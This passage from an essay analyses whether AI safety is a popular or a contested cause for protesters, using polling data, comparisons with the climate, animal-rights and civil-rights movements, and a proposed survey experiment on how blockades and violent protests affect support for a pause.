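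That makes a large and lasting backfire against regulation unlikely. But each survey had only about 1,300 respondents, so a fall of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed, and other alarming news about AI could have cancelled out a larger fall. The answers also don't show what people thought of a pause. Over the same months, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, though the shooting in Indianapolis may have slowed the growth.

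*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes an experiment that Social Change Lab has since run on messages about AI. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then had chances to act, such as signing a real petition. On an index of how well each harm mobilised people, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly recommends campaigning on everyday harms to make AI a more prominent political issue.

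These results concern campaigners' messages rather than their tactics, but they suggest a problem for groups that protest about extinction. A blockade might make more people aware of the danger without persuading many of them to act.

### Four causes compared

The climate and animal rights figures below are British, and the civil rights and AI figures are American. The entries on personal cost are judgements, because none of the polls measured it directly.

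| | Climate | Animal rights | Civil rights, 1963–64 | AI, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the broad goal | University of Bristol: 82% called climate change important | Animal Think Tank: 89% cared strongly about farmed animals' welfare | Schwartz: 71% of whites supported equal access to public places | AP-NORC: about 80% thought human control highly important |
| Support for the specific demand | YouGov: 38% for a ban on new oil and gas, 39% against | Animal Think Tank: 25% for a law that would end meat, milk and eggs | Gallup: 61% for a law on equal service, but 23% for strict enforcement from the start | Verasight: 67% for a temporary pause. AI Policy Institute: 21% for a temporary ban over safety standards |
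| Salience | Fairly high: about 27% named the environment a top-three issue after the 2019 blockades | Low | High, with a major bill before Congress | Low: last of 13 issues in Gold's September poll |
| Partisan division | Wide: 49% of Labour voters and 16% of Conservatives for a ban on new oil and gas | Narrow on modest reforms in the United States | Mostly regional: equal access had 82% support among whites outside the South, 42% among southern whites | A gap of 5 to 22 points on whether AI is moving too fast |
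| Personal cost of the demand | Possibly higher energy bills and lost jobs | A new diet for most people | Little money for most whites, but an end to their privileges under segregation | Unclear, perhaps slower medical progress |
| Organised opposition | Oil and gas companies and, until 2024, the government | Farming and meat companies | White Citizens' Councils and southern state governments | Parts of the AI industry and the Trump administration |

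All four causes had large majorities behind their broad goals, so that support can't explain why some causes are popular and others contested. Support for their specific demands differs much more. AI resembles animal rights in its low salience and in how far support drops from the broad goal to the stronger demands. But if guilt about eating meat caused much of the backlash against animal rights protest, AI protesters may avoid that backlash.

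### The case for calling AI a popular cause

In 2026, most Democrats and most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, and about two-thirds of Americans support a temporary pause when polls don't offer safety standards as an alternative. Few of the demands that have led protesters to block doors had that much public support at the start.

Some of the protesters' targets also partly agree with them. Leaders of companies developing the most advanced models have called for a slower pace, and Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Protesters can therefore ask why companies continue work that their own leaders say should slow down. This is the mismatch between opinion and policy that Colin Davis thought disruption could expose.

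The prospect of falling behind China doesn't seem to remove public support for AI regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters. Most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll for a coalition of creative organisations, many of whose members see AI as a threat to their jobs.

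On this reading, AI's low salience is an opportunity for protesters, because a blockade could lead people who already agree with them to treat the issue as a priority.

### The case for calling it a contested cause

The polls on China covered stricter regulation, not a halt. Trump opposes even a slowdown because of competition with China. Many people who tell pollsters they want a pause might settle for mandatory safety standards.

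Most of the public also knows little about superintelligence, so early support for banning it may be fragile. A blockade may be the first thing some people hear about the issue, and those who dislike the blockade could associate the issue with the arrested protesters.

The opposition is well funded. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The essay also warns that if one party adopts AI safety as its cause, the other will turn against it. Disruptive protest could speed up this partisan split if politicians use an unpopular group to discredit AI safety policy, as Conservative ministers did with Just Stop Oil and climate policy.

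Both readings are partly right because they describe different demands. Guaranteed human control is popular, while a permanent ban on AGI is contested. A temporary pause is popular but could become contested if a government proposed strict safety standards.

### Arguments within and about the movement

AI safety advocates have historically worked behind the scenes, and they disagree about whether to seek mass support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, describe civil society's response as small and split between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. The three researchers work for Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements and so has some stake in one forming around AI.

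By contrast, Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that advocates who try to make AI safety a popular cause will summon "spirits" they cannot control and make the policy debate worse. The attack on Altman's home somewhat supports this worry. Organisers condemned it, but a movement that tells millions of people they may soon die can't control how each of them responds.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both PauseAI and Stop AI, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young and anxious followers even without calls for violence. PauseAI replies that frightened people will look for ways to act whether or not a movement exists, and that peaceful groups give them company and urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made a similar argument for nonviolent direct action. Both effects could occur, and a few attacks are too little evidence to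 show which is larger.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring the violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. Elmore expects the public to tell these groups apart more easily as it learns more about AI. If Elmore is right, people are more likely to blame the wider movement for the violence now than they will be in a few years.

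Supporters of AI protest also look for precedents in protests against other technologies. *Go Mobilize* studies European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s for lessons on how to win a pause. That campaign may be a closer match than the civil rights movement, because it tried to stop companies from using a profitable new technology whose risks were in dispute. But it's difficult to credit any one tactic for its success.

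### What each reading predicts

People will probably dislike protesters who block doors, and dislike violent ones even more, whether the cause is popular or contested. A poll that only asks whether people approve of Stop AI therefore can't show which kind of cause it has. The two cases differ in how the protests affect support for the demand and for moderate groups such as PauseAI.

| | If AI is a popular cause | If AI is a contested cause |
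|---|---|---|
| Disruptive protest and support for a pause | Little change | A fall, mostly among people who would settle for safety standards |
| Disruptive protest and salience | More sympathisers make AI a priority | Opponents become active at least as fast as sympathisers |
| Violent protest and support for a pause | Little lasting change | A fall, as the debate turns to crime and extremism |
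| Violent protest and support for PauseAI | Steady or higher if PauseAI condemns it | Lower, through guilt by association |

These predictions extrapolate from the usual claim, which the evidence on other causes only partly supports. Constructive disruption would instead predict that opponents of a pause might become more willing to accept safety standards to end the protests. Support for a pause could then fall while support for regulation rose. Stop AI would consider that a failure, but many moderates would consider it a success.

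Pressure on companies could also work differently from pressure on voters. Birmingham's businessmen agreed to desegregate together, so none had to fear that customers would defect to a segregated rival. An AI company that paused alone would have no such protection. Even if protesters made Anthropic's position uncomfortable, they might need an agreement among companies, or a law, before it could concede without losing customers to competitors.

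### A survey to tell them apart

A national survey taken before and after the next blockade would probably detect no change in opinion, because few people are likely to hear about four arrests outside an office. An experiment could guarantee that participants hear about the protest. To measure their sympathy beforehand, researchers would need to question the same people twice, at least a week apart.

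The first questionnaire would include separate questions on the demands for guaranteed human control, a temporary pause, and a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has ready-made questions on slowing AI and on banning advanced AI, each with a seven-point scale. Respondents would also choose between a pause and mandatory safety standards, rank AI against other issues, and state their political party.

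In the second questionnaire, a control group would read an unrelated article. Everyone else would read about one protest, with its demand chosen at random from the three and its tactic chosen at random from a lawful rally, a blockade of an AI company's doors and a firebombing at an executive's home. The company and the activists should be fictional, since people already have opinions about OpenAI. The protest articles would need to match in length and in how clearly they explain the demand.

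Researchers would then repeat the earlier questions before mentioning any other group. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* used this order, asking about policies before introducing Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth. Participants would then read about a moderate group that wants a pause. This group would condemn the other group's tactics in half of the questionnaires and not mention them in the rest. Participants could also write to a legislator or donate part of their payment to a campaign, which would test their willingness to act better than asking them about it.

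If a blockade made AI a higher priority for people without reducing support for a pause, that would be evidence for the popular-cause reading. If it moved people from supporting a pause to supporting safety standards, or away from both, that would be evidence for the contested-cause reading. If a blockade for human control gained support while the same blockade for a permanent ban lost it, the most likely explanation would be the popularity of the demand, because the issue and the tactic would be the same. But three demands are very few, and they differ in more than popularity, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment on other issues to test the general claim.

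Researchers would need a large sample. If the blockade's effects on sympathisers and resistant observers differed by 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 3,100 people across the blockade and control groups, half of them sympathisers and half resistant, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference for one demand. If only one in five were resistant, they would need about 4,900. They could reduce these numbers by recruiting extra resistant observers and adjusting for each person's earlier answers.

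A third questionnaire a month later would show whether any change lasted, since the backlash against the Grand National protest had mostly faded after six months. A carefully matched story can isolate the effect of a blockade, but most people will learn about the next one from journalists, who may not mention what the protesters wanted. Researchers could therefore also give a separate group real news reports, as Vandeweerdt did with climate protests.
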